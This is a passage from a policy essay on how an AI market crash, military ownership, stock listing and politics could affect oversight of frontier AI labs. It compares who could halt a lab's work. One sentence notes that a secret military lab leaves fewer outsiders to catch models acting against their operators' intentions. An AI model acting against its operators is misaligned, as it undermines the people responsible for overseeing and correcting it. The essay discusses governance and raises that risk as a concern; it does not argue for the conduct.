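A lab with other customers can refuse the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its technology for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company, according to Voss. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August 2026. Anthropic could hold out because private customers pay most of its bills. In a crunch, a lab that relied on one large defense contract might have to accept whatever uses the department wanted.

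Military ownership would reduce some risks. A defense lab doesn't need to sell its best model to millions of people, so criminals would have fewer chances to misuse it, and military security might make it harder to steal. The government could still misuse it. The risk that models act against their operators' intentions could grow, because fewer outsiders would be looking for signs of it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR investigated and published a detailed report. A secret lab could call in outside experts with security clearances, but they could not publish what they found.

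The Manhattan Project kept even congressional investigators away. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee audited military spending, asked about its huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. Stimson did not brief him fully until Truman became president in April 1945.

Employees have more power when their work is not secret. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google let its contract expire in response. Other companies took over the work, and the program continued. Staff in a classified lab could go to prison for telling the public about their work.

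Public companies have to disclose much more than private ones, but the disclosures are meant for investors. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to look like a normal company.

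Even so, a stock market listing makes safety promises harder to break quietly. If a listed company tells investors that it tests its models and then skips the tests, investors can sue, and employees who report the deception have some legal protection against being fired. Those safeguards weaken when a lab becomes part of a much larger company. Alphabet's accounts, for example, do not list Google DeepMind's safety spending separately.

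### A rush when the money comes back

A crunch could delay progress and then cause a sudden jump. Suppose labs train on a fifth of the chips they used before, while algorithms become four times as efficient over two years. New models then have 0.8 times the effective compute of the old ones (0.2 × 4), so the frontier seems to have stalled. When investors return and the labs train on all the chips again, effective compute rises fivefold in one training run.

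By the earlier estimate from Whitfill and colleagues, a fivefold increase in effective compute roughly doubles the time horizon, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. A twentyfold jump would lengthen it only about fourfold, equal to about eight months of progress. That jump might be manageable, but it could come after the lab had dismissed the people who test for dangerous abilities, and without an intermediate model to provide early warning.

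Old chips would fuel such a rush for only a few years. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University also doubts that newcomers could use three-year-old chips bought at fire-sale prices to challenge companies that can afford the latest ones. A later rush would more likely come from the surviving large companies filling empty buildings with new chips. At the earlier rate of improvement, a dollar would buy 2.7 times as much computing after three years, and the buildings would already have power.

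### Would a crash discredit the warnings?

In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Leicht argues that a crash would hurt AI policy more than AI itself. Investors have placed bets that can't all pay off. For example, data centers built to give every country its own supply of AI will lose money if a few countries run AI for the whole world. When some of these bets fail, nervous investors may sell the rest and politicians may conclude that AI was a bubble. Leicht thinks the largest developers would carry on, because they have committed funding for the next few years of computing and many of their researchers believe in the mission.

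People who warn about AI would have more trouble recovering. They earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected, and a crash would look like proof that they were wrong, even if the models kept improving. Rules against catastrophic risks would suffer most, because they depend on politicians believing that AI will become very powerful. Leicht expects populists to gain instead, with campaigns that attack AI companies but ignore those risks. He advises people who warn about AI to keep quiet for a while after a crash, because insisting that they had predicted technical progress, not share prices, would annoy policymakers.

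Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues against many on the left who already dismiss warnings about AI risk as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps Big Tech. A crash would make their dismissal more persuasive.

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) expects a crash to have the opposite political effect. Remmelt argues that executives short of money would struggle to resist efforts to restrict their companies, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste and harm. Another Remmelt essay, listed in *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, calls a crash "our best bet for restricting AI".

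The industry's political money has been unreliable even in a boom. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund then disclosed no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favor AI safety became a major source of campaign money. A crash could reduce those groups' funding too, since Anthropic gave $20 million to one of them in February. Alphabet and Meta, however, could keep paying lobbyists from their advertising income.

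After past crashes, Congress mostly regulated whatever had cost investors money. Five weeks after WorldCom admitted its fraud in June 2002, President George W. Bush signed a strict law on company accounts. Lawmakers can also loosen rules to revive a weak economy, as in 2012, when they let smaller companies sell shares with less disclosure. After an AI crash, Congress could easily pass laws about off-balance-sheet debt and electricity bills without requiring anyone to test a model.

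Leicht and Remmelt could therefore both be right that AI companies would lose political support, but they disagree about whether the resulting laws would address the most serious risks. Leicht's argument has weakened somewhat since 2025, because advocates can now point to a real event, the Hugging Face attack, whatever happens to share prices. Remmelt's plan requires advocates to have a bill ready, since public attention might last only a few months. A bailout could use up that attention. Andrew Odlyzko, a historian of financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that another bailout would probably deepen political polarization and might create "true populist movements".

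### Who could order a stop

| Who decides | How they could stop a lab | What outsiders could see | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Replace the directors, if they have enough votes | Accounts, risk warnings and the share price | Buy shares, campaign or sue |
| Controlling founder | Give the order | The same, if the company is listed | Sell shares, resign or press for regulation |
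| Foreign state fund | Refuse to invest again | Often little more than the size of the stake | Ask the US government to use export licenses or investment reviews |
| Congress | Refuse funding or pass a ban | Hearings, budgets and audits | Vote and lobby |
| Defense department | Give the order, unless the president objects | Very little if the work is secret | Appeal to a few congressional committees |

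Anthropic's new shareholders could not vote to halt a project, because the founders can outvote them. These shareholders include ordinary savers, for whom the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its offering (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors could halt a project, though Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

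Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its work affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law, investors who together own $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue if they believe the directors have failed to do this. Before the listing, they would have needed 2 percent of the company, worth about $30 billion at the offering price. They would probably lose, because the law protects any informed decision that a sensible director without a conflict of interest could make, but a lawsuit could reveal internal documents.

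A foreign state fund can buy part of a lab after a crash without gaining any say in how the lab is run. When FTX went bankrupt, it owned about 8 percent of Anthropic. In 2024 an investment company owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state fund, became the largest buyer of those shares, paying about $500 million for stock with no voting rights.

The US government can already act quickly against a private lab. In June 2026, it imposed brief export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them. Both models went offline worldwide within 90 minutes and stayed offline for at least two weeks, according to dyb in *The AI Correction*, a personal blog. Such an order keeps customers from using a model but would not necessarily stop the lab from training the next one.

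Congress could go further and ban dangerous training at every American lab, whoever paid for it, but the law would have to cover the military explicitly. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for defense or national security, and a similar exemption in a US law would let the Pentagon continue work that private labs had to stop. A company could challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did over the blacklisting, but a lab that belonged to the Defense Department would have no separate company to bring the case. The officials responsible for stopping the lab could also be the ones who had asked Congress to fund it.
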